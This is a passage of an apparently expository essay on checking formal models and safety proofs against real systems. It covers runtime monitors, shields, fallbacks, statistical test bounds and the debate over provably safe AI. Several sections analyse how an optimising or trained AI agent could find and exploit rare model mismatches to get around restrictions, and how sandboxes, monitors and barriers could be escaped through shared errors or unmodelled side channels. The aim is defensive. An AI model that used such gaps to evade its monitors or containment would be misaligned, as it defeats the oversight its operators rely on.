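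Fox and Myreen skipped every instruction that the model classed as unpredictable. The model wrongly put a group of shift instructions in this class, so the tests never ran them and couldn't reveal that the model also decoded them incorrectly. Testers should therefore choose inputs from the manual or from records of real use, rather than use the model to select them. Fox and Myreen also couldn't fully test certain instructions that depend on the rest of the system, including LDREX, which played a part in seL4's covert channel.

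Simple inputs miss bugs that appear only when several features interact. Yang and colleagues tested programs of different sizes, spending 24 hours on each size, and found the largest number of distinct crashes with programs of about 81 kilobytes, far longer than a test a person would normally write.

Many models allow more than one outcome, so engineers can't compare the real system with a single prediction. They can instead use trace validation, which means logging the real system's steps and checking that they form a possible path through the model. *SysMoBench* (2025) uses this to grade models written by AI. A person or program must match the names in the log to those in the model, and an error there can hide a real difference between the system and the model or create a false one.

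These comparisons cover only what the model represents. For example, a phone can reinstall a Wi-Fi key even without an attacker if noise destroys the fourth message. A log of that event would have matched the old handshake model because the model had no packet counter. Testers should therefore record more than the model contains and look for runs that have the same values for the model's variables but differ in some other way that matters.

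### Insert errors on purpose

If an engineer breaks something important in the code, the proof should fail. Fonseca and colleagues call this check negative testing. It changes the implementation, while the vacuity tests described earlier mostly change the model or the requirement.

IronFleet's server tracks requests so that a request that arrives twice takes effect only once. Without this, a client that resends "add one to the counter" because it got no reply might add two. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the code still passed verification because the specification didn't require the feature. A programmer could have broken it by accident without the verifier reporting an error. IronFleet's developers said they already knew this and had a different understanding of what the specification should guarantee. They added a clarifying comment to the code.

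Fonseca and colleagues then wrote a tool that makes such changes at random. Depending on the function, it took an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts to disable the feature in a way that still passed. This is slow if each attempt requires rerunning the verifier, so it helps to choose the functions by hand.

An engineer can also insert errors into the model to check whether comparing it with the real system detects them. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) did this for the payment software of his own restaurant. He had recorded 101 steps of the running software, and his model reproduced all of them. When he removed the rule for payments where the bank approves only part of the amount, only the three steps that involved this rule stopped matching. He got the same result with a rule about cancelled payments. If removing a rule had made no difference,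 he would have known that his recordings didn't test it.

### Test against the real environment

Dubray's software keeps the restaurant's till in agreement with a card terminal and a payment company, Finix. If the till requests a payment and gets no reply, Finix may or may not have received the request. The till therefore sends the request again with the same identifier, so that Finix can recognise a duplicate and not charge the customer twice. If the first request arrived, Finix replies with an error that includes a reference to the existing payment, which the till is supposed to use to find out what happened.

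Dubray's audit found seven gaps in how the software handles failures. The model revealed five, and the test program, which runs the real code through chosen scenarios, revealed two. He reproduced three of the seven by running the real code, but all of these runs and all 101 recorded steps used an emulator that imitates Finix.

He then sent one duplicate request to Finix's test sandbox. The reply had the payment reference in a different place from where the till's software looked, so the software couldn't recognise the reply and could never run its procedure for recovering from duplicates.

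The emulator put the reference where the software expected it, and the formal model assumed that the software would find it. Dubray and his AI models had produced the emulator, the software and the formal model from the same understanding of Finix, so no number of tests against the emulator would have exposed the mistake. Luckily, the mistake also kept the recovery procedure from running, and that procedure contained one of the seven gaps, which could have lost track of a charge. The till instead leaves the payment for a later check, which is slower but safer.

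A sandbox can also differ from the live service. Dubray's test didn't use a physical card, and it covered only one version of Finix's interface.

Reid describes a similar problem at ARM. A test disagreed with the company's reference simulator, and somebody changed the test to match the simulator. Years of work on an executable version of ARM's official specification later showed that the original test had been right. The simulator had followed an error in the English text of the manual. When two sources disagree, an engineer should find out which one is correct before changing either, and a third source can help.

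Comparing several sources works best if different people made them. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program. Dubray's model, code and emulator were much less independent. This lack of independence is likely to become more common as AI systems write the code, its model and its tests, because the same misunderstanding can end up in all three. Even one test against something outside the project can then be more useful than thousands of internal tests.

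Some failures are too rare or too dangerous to cause on purpose in the real environment. An engineer can use a simulator for those, after checking its responses in ordinary cases against those of the real environment.

### What 10,000 successful tests establish

Suppose an engineer compares 10,000 randomly chosen actions with the model and finds no mismatch. The 95% upper bound on the mismatch rate is then about 3 in 10,000, because (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. In general, N tests without a mismatch give a bound of about 3/N.

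That rate permits about 300 mismatches in a million actions, which an agent that takes ten actions a second reaches in 28 hours. If one mismatch could be disastrous, the engineer might want at most a 5% chance of any mismatch in a million actions. To establish this with 95% confidence, she would need about 58 million tests without a mismatch.

Real software can have bugs so rare that tests miss them. Yang and colleagues ran a million random programs through several versions of the compiler LLVM. Version 2.8 mistranslated about two in a million. A run of 10,000 tests would have had a 98% chance of missing the bugs.

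The bound also requires tests that are independent and resemble real use. The 10,000 actions may not be independent if they come from 100 long runs. If all the actions in a run tend to succeed or fail together, the engineer effectively has 100 tests, and the bound rises to 3%. Dubray chose his 23 scenarios because they were difficult, so the 101 steps in them are useful for finding errors but don't give a bound on how often errors happen in the restaurant.

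### When an optimiser looks for mismatches

The bound fails if something selects actions because of what a mismatch allows. For example, Verdi's server used line breaks to separate commands but didn't check for line breaks inside the data that clients sent. A client could hide a second command inside the name of an item, and the server would carry out both. Millions of tests with ordinary names would have passed, but an attacker who knew about the bug could trigger it every time.

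We can calculate how quickly the bound weakens in a simple case. Suppose an agent drafts n possible actions, each with the same probability p of causing a mismatch as the tested actions. It then picks the one that scores best on some measure. It can pick a mismatch only if at least one of the n drafts is a mismatch, so

P(the chosen action causes a mismatch) ≤ n × p

With p at most 0.0003, the limit is 3% for an agent that chooses among 100 drafts. For an agent that chooses among 3,400, it is more than 100%, so the 10,000 tests no longer guarantee anything. The true probability may be much lower, because the mismatch might not score well. But if mismatches let the agent get around a restriction that lowers its score, they could easily score highest.

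Training can have a stronger effect. Suppose one action in a million causes a mismatch that earns a high reward. An AI system that tries a million actions during training has a 63% chance of finding it. Training then makes that action more likely, and the system may eventually use it whenever it can. The search that produced the radio circuits worked this way.

Murray and van Oorschot argue that fuzzing, which tests a program with large numbers of generated inputs, gives assurance only if the program in use never reaches a state that it didn't reach during testing. They think the chance of meeting this condition is vanishingly small for any non-trivial program.

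### What adversarial testing can add

In adversarial testing, people or programs try to cause mismatches between the model and the real system instead of sampling ordinary behaviour. This can find problems that random tests would almost never reach. For example, the processor observation model passed 20,000 random tests but failed more targeted ones. Engineers can then use each mismatch as a concrete example to correct the model.

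If adversarial testers find nothing, they can't use the 3/N formula, because their attempts aren't a random sample of what the AI system will do. The result depends on their skill and how long they try. Code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run, isn't a reliable substitute. Yang and colleagues found that adding programs generated by Csmith to the existing tests for two compilers barely increased coverage, even though those programs exposed many new bugs.

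An engineer can measure the testers' skill by planting mismatches for them to find. If she plants 20 chosen at random and the testers find them all, she can be 95% confident that they would miss less than 14% of mismatches of that kind. But somebody has already thought of the planted mismatches, and the real ones may be harder to find. An AI system more capable than the testers may also find mismatches that they could not.

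For a small enough system, an engineer can do better than sampling or searching. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) describes the Wp method, which generates tests from a finite-state model. If the real system has at most k more states than the model and behaves differently from it, at least one test will reveal the difference. Unlike the statistical bound, this guarantee holds even if an optimiser chooses the inputs, as long as the tests include every kind of input it can send.

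The weak point is the assumption about k. Verdi's memory crash happened only when a server was more than 500,000 requests behind, so catching it might have required a k at least that large, and the number of tests grows very quickly with k. An AI agent with a long memory and access to a computer has far too many states for this method, but a small component, such as the code that checks the agent's actions, might have few enough.

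Reid and his colleagues at ARM used a model checker to compare the official specification with the designs of five processors. For the basic instructions, the comparison covered every integer input, and it revealed a misunderstanding of the specification that ordinary tests had missed. But it mostly left out the memory system and the security mechanisms, and it checked the processor designs rather than the finished chips, so it would not reveal an effect like Rowhammer.

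## Limit the damage when the model is wrong

Testing misses some mismatches between the model and the real system, so the system must be able to encounter one without causing a disaster. Permitting only a narrow set of actions limits the damage the agent can do in any situation. Engineers can also compare the running system with its model and avoid relying on a single model.

### Derive a monitor from the proof

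A runtime monitor is a program that compares a running system with its model and triggers a safe response when they disagree. An alarm that goes off when a tank overflows can't prevent the overflow, so the monitor has to check more than the safety requirement itself. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method that derives a better check from the model and proves that it is sufficient.

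Their example is a water tank whose level x must stay between 0 and m. At least once every ε seconds, a controller measures the level and sets the flow f into the tank (a negative flow drains it). The model allows any flow from −1 to (m − x)/ε, so the tank can't overfill before the next measurement. The level then changes at the rate f. Once the engineer has proved that the modelled tank never overflows, ModelPlex produces a monitor as follows:

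1. Take two consecutive measurements. Call the old level x, the new level x⁺, the flow in between f⁺ and the time that passed t⁺.
2. Ask whether the model has a run that leads from the first measurement to the second. In the logic of KeYmaera X, this question is the formula ⟨α⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺). Here α is one round of the model, and ⟨α⟩ means that at least one run of α ends with the condition in brackets true.
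3. Replace each part of α with a condition on the measurements. The choice of flow becomes a pair of limits on f⁺, and the equation of motion becomes x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺.
4. Drop every condition that the theorem prover can prove in advance.
5. While the system runs, evaluate the remaining conditions after each measurement, and switch to a fallback if any of them is false.

For the tank, the remaining conditions are

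−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

Suppose a 10-litre tank contains 6 litres and the controller lets in 1 litre per second for 2 seconds. The tank should then contain 8 litres. If it contains 8.5 litres, the alarm goes off while there is still room for 1.5 more.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in an allowed state and every pair of measurements passes the monitor's check, the real system meets its safety requirement at each measurement. The engineer no longer has to show that every real run is a run of the model, because the monitor checks the run in progress.

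This check detects a bad command only after the command has taken effect. ModelPlex therefore also derives a controller monitor, which checks each command before it reaches the valves. It also derives a prediction monitor, which checks whether the tank would stay safe until the next measurement even if the water behaved somewhat differently from the model. In a simulation with measurements every 2 seconds, the controller monitor rejected an excessive flow at 4 seconds. When a small extra inflow began at 12 seconds, the model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, and the fallback kept the tank safe. A check on commands alone would not have detected the extra inflow.

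A controller monitor uses only the commands and the current state, so it works even when the controller is too complicated to verify. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies ModelPlex to a car driven by a neural network. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs from the model to the running program and tested the result on robots. The proofs still assume that the model describes the physical surroundings correctly, and the monitors check that assumption during operation.

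With real sensors, the exact equation x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ would fail at almost every measurement, so the engineer has to extend the model with limits on measurement error and disturbances and prove safety again. Wider limits cause fewer false alarms, but the controller has to leave more room in the tank.

### An alarm that comes too late

The self-driving car discussed earlier can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road but only 4 m/s² on a slippery one. Suppose the engineer proved it safe on the assumption of 8 m/s², and its speed sensor is accurate to within 0.05 m/s. During full braking, the speed should fall by 0.8 m/s every tenth of a second. Two measurements can be wrong by 0.1 m/s in total, so a simple monitor is:

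```
if full_braking and old_speed - new_speed < 0.7:
    raise_alarm()
```

On the slippery road the speed falls by only 0.4 m/s in the first tenth of a second of full braking, and the alarm goes off. A car that was travelling at 30 m/s towards an obstacle 60 m away is now travelling at 29.6 m/s with 57 m left, and it needs 109.5 m to stop. The alarm is correct and almost immediate, but the brakes are already fully on, so the only thing the fallback can add is steering.

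If the fallback is to brake, the alarm has to come while the obstacle is still beyond the car's real stopping distance. At 30 m/s on the slippery road, that distance is almost twice the car's detection range. The alarm therefore has to come before there is any obstacle to avoid, for example from a brief brake test on an empty road. The car can then slow to 21.9 m/s, the safe speed for a slippery road.

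Ordinary driving wouldn't give this warning, because braking gently at 2 m/s² works equally well on both roads. The monitor may find nothing wrong until the first emergency stop. For each assumption that a monitor is supposed to check, the engineer should ask whether normal operation ever tests it, and should schedule a test if it doesn't.

### Variables that the monitor leaves out

One objection to runtime monitors is that they miss whatever the model leaves out, such as the website lookup in the toy example.

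The objection is correct, and the ModelPlex theorem has the same limit. Its basic version assumes that everything the model doesn't change stays constant in reality. Another version lets other quantities, such as the water temperature, change freely, provided that the model, the monitor and the safety requirement don't depend on them. This version doesn't help if the safety requirement should have mentioned one of those quantities.

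Mitsch and Platzer offer a partial remedy. An engineer can add any variable she can measure to the monitor and require it to stay constant. For the agent with the secret file, she could add the number of packets that have left the network card. Any increase would then set off the alarm, even if her model leaves out website lookups. But she still has to think of monitoring the network card, and the first packet may already contain the secret, so she should block packets as well as count them.

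A measurement can also be misleading. If a car's wheels lock on ice, a wheel-speed sensor will show a sudden stop while the car keeps sliding. The braking monitor above would accept this reading as effective braking, so the monitor needs a second way to measure the car's motion, such as an accelerometer.

### A fallback that works when the model is wrong

An alarm shows that the model is wrong, but the proof that the fallback is safe may depend on the same model. For example, the water tank's fallback is to drain, which it can't do if the alarm went off because the outlet valve is stuck.

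Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no method can guarantee safety if reality may differ from the model without limit. Their prediction monitor needs a bound on the difference, and it switches to the fallback while the system would still be safe under the worst difference within that bound. The bound also belongs on the assumption list.

A good fallback relies on as little of the model as possible. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off. If a pipe bursts, the brakes come on without anyone having to predict which pipe would burst or send a command.

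The obvious fallback for an AI agent is to stop it, but stopping takes time, as OpenAI's 35-second halt shows, and a half-finished task can be dangerous. If an agent stops while moving a hospital's records to a new database, doctors may not have a complete set of records in either one. The engineer therefore needs a safe stopping point that the system can reach from every state. In this case, the software could keep the old database in use until someone has checked the new one. The engineer should also trigger the fallback in the real system from time to time, including in the middle of tasks.

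### Start cautiously and relax the limits

A system depends less on alarms if it starts with pessimistic assumptions and relaxes them as evidence comes in. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the example of a train that must stop before a certain point. When the controller requests an acceleration u, the train's real acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The proof covers every value within given bounds. If the strongest braking the controller can request is B, the train can rely on a deceleration of

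(lowest possible θ) × B − (highest possible φ)

It may speed up only if it could still stop in time at this rate. Measurements then narrow the bounds, with a limit on the probability of error.

For the car, suppose B is 8 m/s², φ is 0 and θ is at least 0.5. The car can rely on 4 m/s² and must stay below 21.9 m/s. If measurements show that θ is at least 0.9, it can rely on 7.2 m/s² and drive at up to 29.4 m/s. Without these measurements, the car is slow but still safe, whereas a car that starts with the optimistic assumption needs them to be safe.

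This example assumes that θ and φ stay the same. A car that learned about its brakes on a dry road would be driving too fast when it reached ice. Feng and colleagues handle one kind of change, a track whose slope varies, by assuming a limit on how quickly the slope can change.

### Keep several candidate models

Sometimes the engineer doesn't know which equations apply, let alone the numbers in them. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early method for this case. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, rewarding it for good results, so the agent may try something dangerous along the way. Their method starts with a set of candidate models, each with a proof of safety and monitors from ModelPlex. It then repeats these steps:

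1. Find the actions that are safe according to every remaining model.
2. Let the learning algorithm choose one of them.
3. Carry out the action and measure the result.
4. Discard every model that the result contradicts.

Suppose the candidate models put the car's deceleration under full braking at 4, 6 and 8 m/s². At first the car must drive slowly enough to be safe if the true value is 4. If it then brakes fully and decelerates at 8 m/s², it can discard the other two models and drive at up to 31 m/s. A second version of the algorithm favours actions that help to tell the models apart, as full braking does here.

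Fulton and Platzer prove that the algorithm never discards an accurate candidate and the system never enters an unsafe state, provided that one of the candidates is accurate and there is always at least one action that is safe according to every remaining model. To help engineers produce candidates, they describe automatic changes to a model that update its controller and proof together. One adds noise to the motion, and another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle.

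The algorithm was tested in two simulations. In the first, a car followed another car while an unknown factor distorted its acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, the algorithm had no crashes, compared with 204 for an earlier method, and it also earned more reward. In the second, a car crossed an intersection and then met a pedestrian who might step onto a crosswalk. The algorithm restored all the discarded models when the car reached a new part of the task. The experiments were about finding the accurate model among the candidates, so they don't show what happens when none of the candidates is accurate.

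In that case the published algorithm could fail badly. Suppose the road is icy and the car can brake at only 3 m/s². The car is already going too fast, because it needs 80 m to stop from 21.9 m/s. When it brakes fully, the result contradicts all three candidate models and the algorithm discards them. The algorithm allows any action that every remaining model accepts, so with no models left it allows every action, just after its restrictions have proved too weak. The theorem rules this out by assuming that at least one candidate is accurate. An engineer who uses the method should have the fallback trigger when no models remain.

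### Ranges of probabilities and worst-case reasoning

Later work often replaces the list of models with ranges of probabilities learned from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses such ranges to build a shield, a program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions. The shield starts with a budget equal to the highest acceptable probability of breaking a safety rule. It allows a choice only if the budget needed afterwards, averaged over the possible results under the worst probabilities in the ranges, is no more than the budget left.

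This shield provably allows every policy that is safe for all probabilities in the ranges, and no others. If the ranges contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the safety guarantee also holds with 95% confidence. Experiments show that shields using a single estimate of each probability can violate safety.

For example, suppose an agent has 20 possible actions, each of which causes an accident 5% of the time, and the acceptable limit is 1%. Someone has tried each action 20 times. Each action has a 36% chance of having caused no accidents, so about seven look safe, and a shield that relies on the observed frequencies allows them. But 20 trials without an accident are consistent with an accident rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence. A worst-case shield blocks all 20 actions, and would need about 300 accident-free trials of an action before allowing it.

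Worst-case reasoning over far-fetched possibilities can make a system too cautious to be useful. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen, Malkin and colleagues, 2024) proposes weighing each theory of the world by how well it fits the data, then looking for a plausible theory that predicts a high probability of harm. This gives an upper bound on the true probability of harm, but the bound holds only with some probability, and only if the true theory is among those considered.

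Ranges don't cover events that the model leaves out. An unmodelled channel is a missing transition, so it has no range. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the model and the shield while the agent learns, but it assumes that the engineer already knows every state and every possible transition. *RECREG* (2026) works without known dynamics, but where it uses a learned model, its guarantees require that model to be correctly calibrated. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield that detects when the environment breaks an assumption and then repairs its own specification, but this works only for listed assumptions and only after the environment has broken one.

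*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* illustrates a gap in the data with a delivery robot that finds a shortcut it has rarely used. The robot's model predicts that the route is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. The paper suggests that a verifier should mark such a route as uncertified, however confident the prediction is.

### Detect wrong probabilities

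A single measurement can contradict the equation for the water tank, but it can't contradict a probability unless the model gives the result zero probability. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) collect evidence over many steps by treating the monitor as a gambler who bets against the model.

In their example, an agent moves left or right along a row of cells. According to the model, a move succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%, and otherwise moves the agent in the opposite direction. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so 95% of moves to the right succeed but only 55% of moves to the left.

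The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and stakes all of it at every step. The bets must not be profitable on average under any probability the model allows. For a move to the right, one allowed bet multiplies the money by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if it fails. Even at the highest success rate in the model, the average multiplier is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. In the real wind the money tends to grow, and it reaches 20 units after about 67 steps if the agent always moves right. If the model is right, the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20, so a monitor that raises the alarm at that level has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, however long the system runs.

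How soon the alarm comes depends on what information the bets use. The table gives average times to the alarm for an agent that tries to move left 90% of the time.

| What the monitor uses | Steps until the alarm |
|---|---|
| The true wind, known in advance | about 130 |
| The agent's position before and after each move | about 350 |
| Only the probabilities the model gave to each result | about 1,200 |
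| A separate estimate for every cell and direction | about 2,100 |

The third kind of monitor builds on *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025), which scores how well a model predicts each next state. This monitor can miss a mismatch entirely. If the agent moves left and right equally often, the extra successes when moving with the wind cancel the extra failures when moving against it, and the monitor never detects the wind.

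For an agent that takes ten actions a second, 350 steps last 35 seconds and 2,100 steps last three and a half minutes. Such a monitor can stop a harmful trend, but it is too slow if one wrong action could be disastrous.

### A 1% chance that the model is wrong

A proof may show that a system fails with a probability of at most one in a million per year. This figure assumes that the model is right. The overall probability is

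P(failure) = P(model right) × P(failure if right) + P(model wrong) × P(failure if wrong)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, and that the system then certainly fails. The bound becomes

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

The total chance of failure, 1%, is about 10,000 times the proved figure. If a wrong model leads to failure only one time in ten, the total is about 1,000 times the proved figure. Halving the chance of a wrong model would halve the 1% total, whereas lowering the proved figure to one in a billion would reduce it by less than a hundredth of its value.

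An engineer has to estimate the 1%, because no theorem gives it. One way is to look at how often similar assumptions have turned out to be false in comparable systems. She should report the estimate next to the proved bound, because "one in a million" alone will mislead readers.

Copying the system makes a wrong model more dangerous. If 1,000 systems each had an independent 1% chance of failure, about ten would fail, and people could learn from those and repair the rest. If all 1,000 rely on the same model, there is a 99% chance that hardly any fail and a 1% chance that all of them do.

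### Add layers that fail for different reasons

Suppose an AI agent can cause a disaster only by getting past several barriers, each of which fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply, so three barriers fail together one time in a million. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a modelling error that defeats every barrier at once. With n barriers, the probability that all of them fail is

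0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01ⁿ

| Barriers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a possible shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The second barrier still helps, but the third and fourth add almost nothing. To reduce the risk further, the engineer has to make the shared error less likely or add a barrier that works despite it.

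She can look for shared errors by comparing the barriers' assumption lists. Suppose an agent runs in a verified framework, inside a sandbox, with a monitor on the same computer. All three barriers depend on the operating system working correctly, so one bug in its kernel could defeat them all. Moving the monitor to a separate computer removes that shared dependence. But if the same team designed all three barriers from one list of channels, the agent may still get past them all through a channel missing from that list.

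Even without a shared assumption, the failures may not be independent. The exact rule for two barriers is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails if the first has failed)

An attacker that has broken the first barrier is more likely than average to break the second, as with hybrid cryptographic schemes. The engineer should therefore test each barrier as if the earlier ones had already failed. To test the sandbox, the engineer should give the test agent full control of the framework and see whether it can get out.

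## Judge whether careful modelling can be enough for advanced AI

Designers add monitors and extra barriers because they expect their model to be wrong somewhere. Some researchers hope instead to build models accurate enough that a proof would hold even against an AI system far more capable than its designers. Others think nobody can build such a model for the dangers that matter most. The two sides are often talking about different things, because a "world model" can describe one software interface or the whole of human society.

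### Proofs that no AI could get around

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the most ambitious case in *Provably safe systems*. They expect AI systems to match and then surpass the best human hackers, so a safeguard that has only passed tests will probably fail eventually. But they argue that an AI, however intelligent, "can't do what's provably impossible".

Their plan starts with proof-carrying code, meaning programs that come with a proof that they meet a specification. Special hardware would run only such programs, and devices would check a proof before doing anything dangerous. A DNA synthesis machine wouldn't operate and a drone wouldn't fly without a proof of safety. If terrorists tried to spread an engineered virus, the design software, the computer chips, the DNA machine and the drones would each block them.

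An untrustworthy AI could write the proofs, because the program that checks them can be tiny. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker with 300 lines of Python. In their plan, AI would turn what large neural networks have learned into ordinary programs with proofs, because they consider the networks themselves too messy to verify.

All this depends on their claim that physical, digital and social systems can be "precisely modeled as formal systems". Set theory can express all of mainstream physics and engineering, as they note, but writing down the laws of physics is much easier than deriving from them what a particular machine will do.

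A few laws do give useful limits without a detailed model. Suppose a chip must stay near its data centre and has to prove its location by answering messages. No signal travels faster than about 300,000 km per second, so if the answer arrives within t seconds, whatever sent it is at most

300,000 × t / 2 km away

If a reply arrives within a millisecond, its sender is within 150 km, however clever the sender is, because no signal travels faster than light. But this shows only that something with the chip's secret key is that close. A thief who copied the key could leave the copy behind and take the chip to another continent, so the location check also depends on the assumption that nobody can copy the key, which physics doesn't guarantee.

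Guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed, requires less precision because its world model can include several theories and ranges of probabilities. The truth only has to fall within the possibilities the model covers.

### Missing rules and missing data

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world, which may be as hard as showing that the AI is safe. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a testing library with around a million users, likes formal verification but would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means working out directly what could go wrong and why.

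Biologists don't know all the rules that a formal model of the human body would need. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a minimal set of genes. A human body has about 36 trillion much larger cells, and a virus can take years to do its damage. Biologists also lack the data for such a model. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

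Defenders of the approach reply that nobody has to simulate a body. A DNA machine could compare each order with a list of known pathogens and refuse any match, and an engineer could prove that its software does this correctly. This is a good reply, but the proof would show only that the machine never prints a listed sequence. Biologists would still have to judge whether other sequences are harmless. An attacker could order a virus that isn't on the list, or order a listed one in pieces from several machines. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proof that the design itself was safe for humans, and the reply doesn't answer the objection to that.

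Sceptics also point out that no car or drone comes with a proof that it can't hurt anyone, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money. This is partly because proofs take a lot of work, though they now take less. But work isn't the only obstacle, since even engineers who verify a spacecraft's software don't prove that the spacecraft will land. If half of all Mars missions failed and software caused a fifth of the failures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

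Hatfield-Dodds's preference for threat modelling is harder to assess. A formal model is partly a way to check a threat model, and seL4's proof uncovered several channels. But those channels all ran through things the model already included, and the model left out the exclusive monitor. Formal modelling is therefore worth the effort mainly when most of the danger comes from things engineers already know how to describe.

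### Does the model need every undiscovered bug?

An AI with internet access can send data to billions of computers, many of which have undiscovered flaws. The world model would apparently have to include all those flaws to predict what the data will do. Nobody could build such a model, and anyone who stole it could use it to find the computers with flaws and break into them.

The engineer can instead over-approximate, by assuming that any unverified program that receives data from the AI may do whatever its machine allows. This covers every bug, known or unknown, but makes safety much harder to prove. If the AI can send arbitrary data to a hospital server, and that server can switch off ventilators, then the AI in the model can switch them off too. The engineer has to disconnect the server, restrict what the AI can send it, or prove that it handles every possible message safely.

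So the model has to represent every unverified program within the AI's reach as if an attacker already controlled it, which removes the need for a list of bugs. This may be manageable for an agent that uses ten services, but if the agent can reach the whole internet, almost everything in the model could do almost anything, and no useful theorem would follow. Easier verification helps because each verified program is one fewer to model as hostile.

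### What undecidability rules out

A more radical objection is that computer science rules out safety proofs altogether. It usually rests on Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No checker can tell, for every AI program, whether it would ever send a forbidden command. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose such a checker existed. Take any program P, and write an AI that simulates P until it stops and then sends the command. This AI sends the command exactly when P stops, so the checker could decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

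This argument is valid, but it concerns a checker that must be right about every program. An engineer needs a proof about one system, and she can design that system to make the proof possible. For example, she can prove that a program never sends the command if all it does is print "hello" and stop. A gatekeeper can also accept only programs that come with a valid proof. It will reject some harmless programs, which makes the system less useful, but Rice's theorem doesn't prevent it from being right about every program it accepts.

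Containment verification avoids the difficulty in another way. No algorithm can decide, for every possible AI, whether it will ever ask PocketFlow to read `/etc/passwd`. But PocketFlow can refuse the request with a simple comparison, and Moon and Varshney's proof covers that comparison whatever the AI does.

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that a consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. People who use a proof checker therefore have to take the consistency of its logic on trust, as seL4's developers do.

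A simpler argument does show a serious limit to careful modelling. Two possible worlds could agree on every observation anyone has ever made and differ only in whether some new action by an AI is harmless or disastrous the first time the AI takes it. Reasoning about past observations can't show which of these worlds we live in. An engineer, even a superintelligent one, therefore has to forbid the action, try it somewhere safe, or assume that it resembles actions people already understand.

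### A narrow software boundary

Some people take a position between the two camps. They want to verify only the software around an AI, without trying to prove that the AI itself is good or even correct. They treat verified software as one layer of protection among several.

In one version, the AI can affect the world only by submitting pieces of code, each with a proof that it meets a specification written by humans. This works best for code that takes an input and returns an output without affecting anything else, such as a function that sorts a list, because people can state everything they want from it in a formula. A complete specification is much harder to write for code that sends emails or moves money.

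For a boundary like this, careful modelling can be almost enough. People designed everything in the model and can read most of it. The exceptions, such as undocumented parts of the processor, are fairly few. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, cites practical evidence from HACMS, a US defence project that installed verified components such as seL4 in real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The components withstood sustained attack by testers.

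The software a verified program depends on still needs checking. The blog kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib, a compression library, and finding a memory error in the Lean runtime it relied on.

The guarantee is also narrow. A framework that blocks forbidden file reads does not stop an AI from giving dangerous medical advice. Even a good specification can leave out something important. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They also say that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A lock with that code would meet the specification, which does not require credentials to be hard to guess.

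People who favour this approach concede that a sufficiently capable AI could probably escape through a side channel. They are betting that AI will become extremely good at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous, leaving time to verify a lot of important software. So far, AI is making good progress at writing proofs.

### A physical device

A model of a physical device has to include things that nobody designed, such as friction and weather. If only a few quantities matter, as with the water tank and the train discussed earlier, engineers often know the equations and can measure how far the device departs from them. Ammann describes a standard arrangement for such devices, in which a certificate covers the combined behaviour of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller. The main controller can then be a neural network.

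How well careful modelling works depends more on the surroundings than on the device. A train runs on its own track, where its operators control most of what happens, while a car shares the road with children, cyclists and fallen branches. An engineer can prove that the car stops in time for any obstacle that its sensors detect at 60 m. But the guarantee also depends on the sensors detecting a child in a dark coat at that distance. The evidence for that comes from tests, and the sensors' error rate limits the value of the whole guarantee. Even in controlled surroundings, modelling alone can't justify a strong guarantee, but careful modelling combined with measurement and a monitor can.

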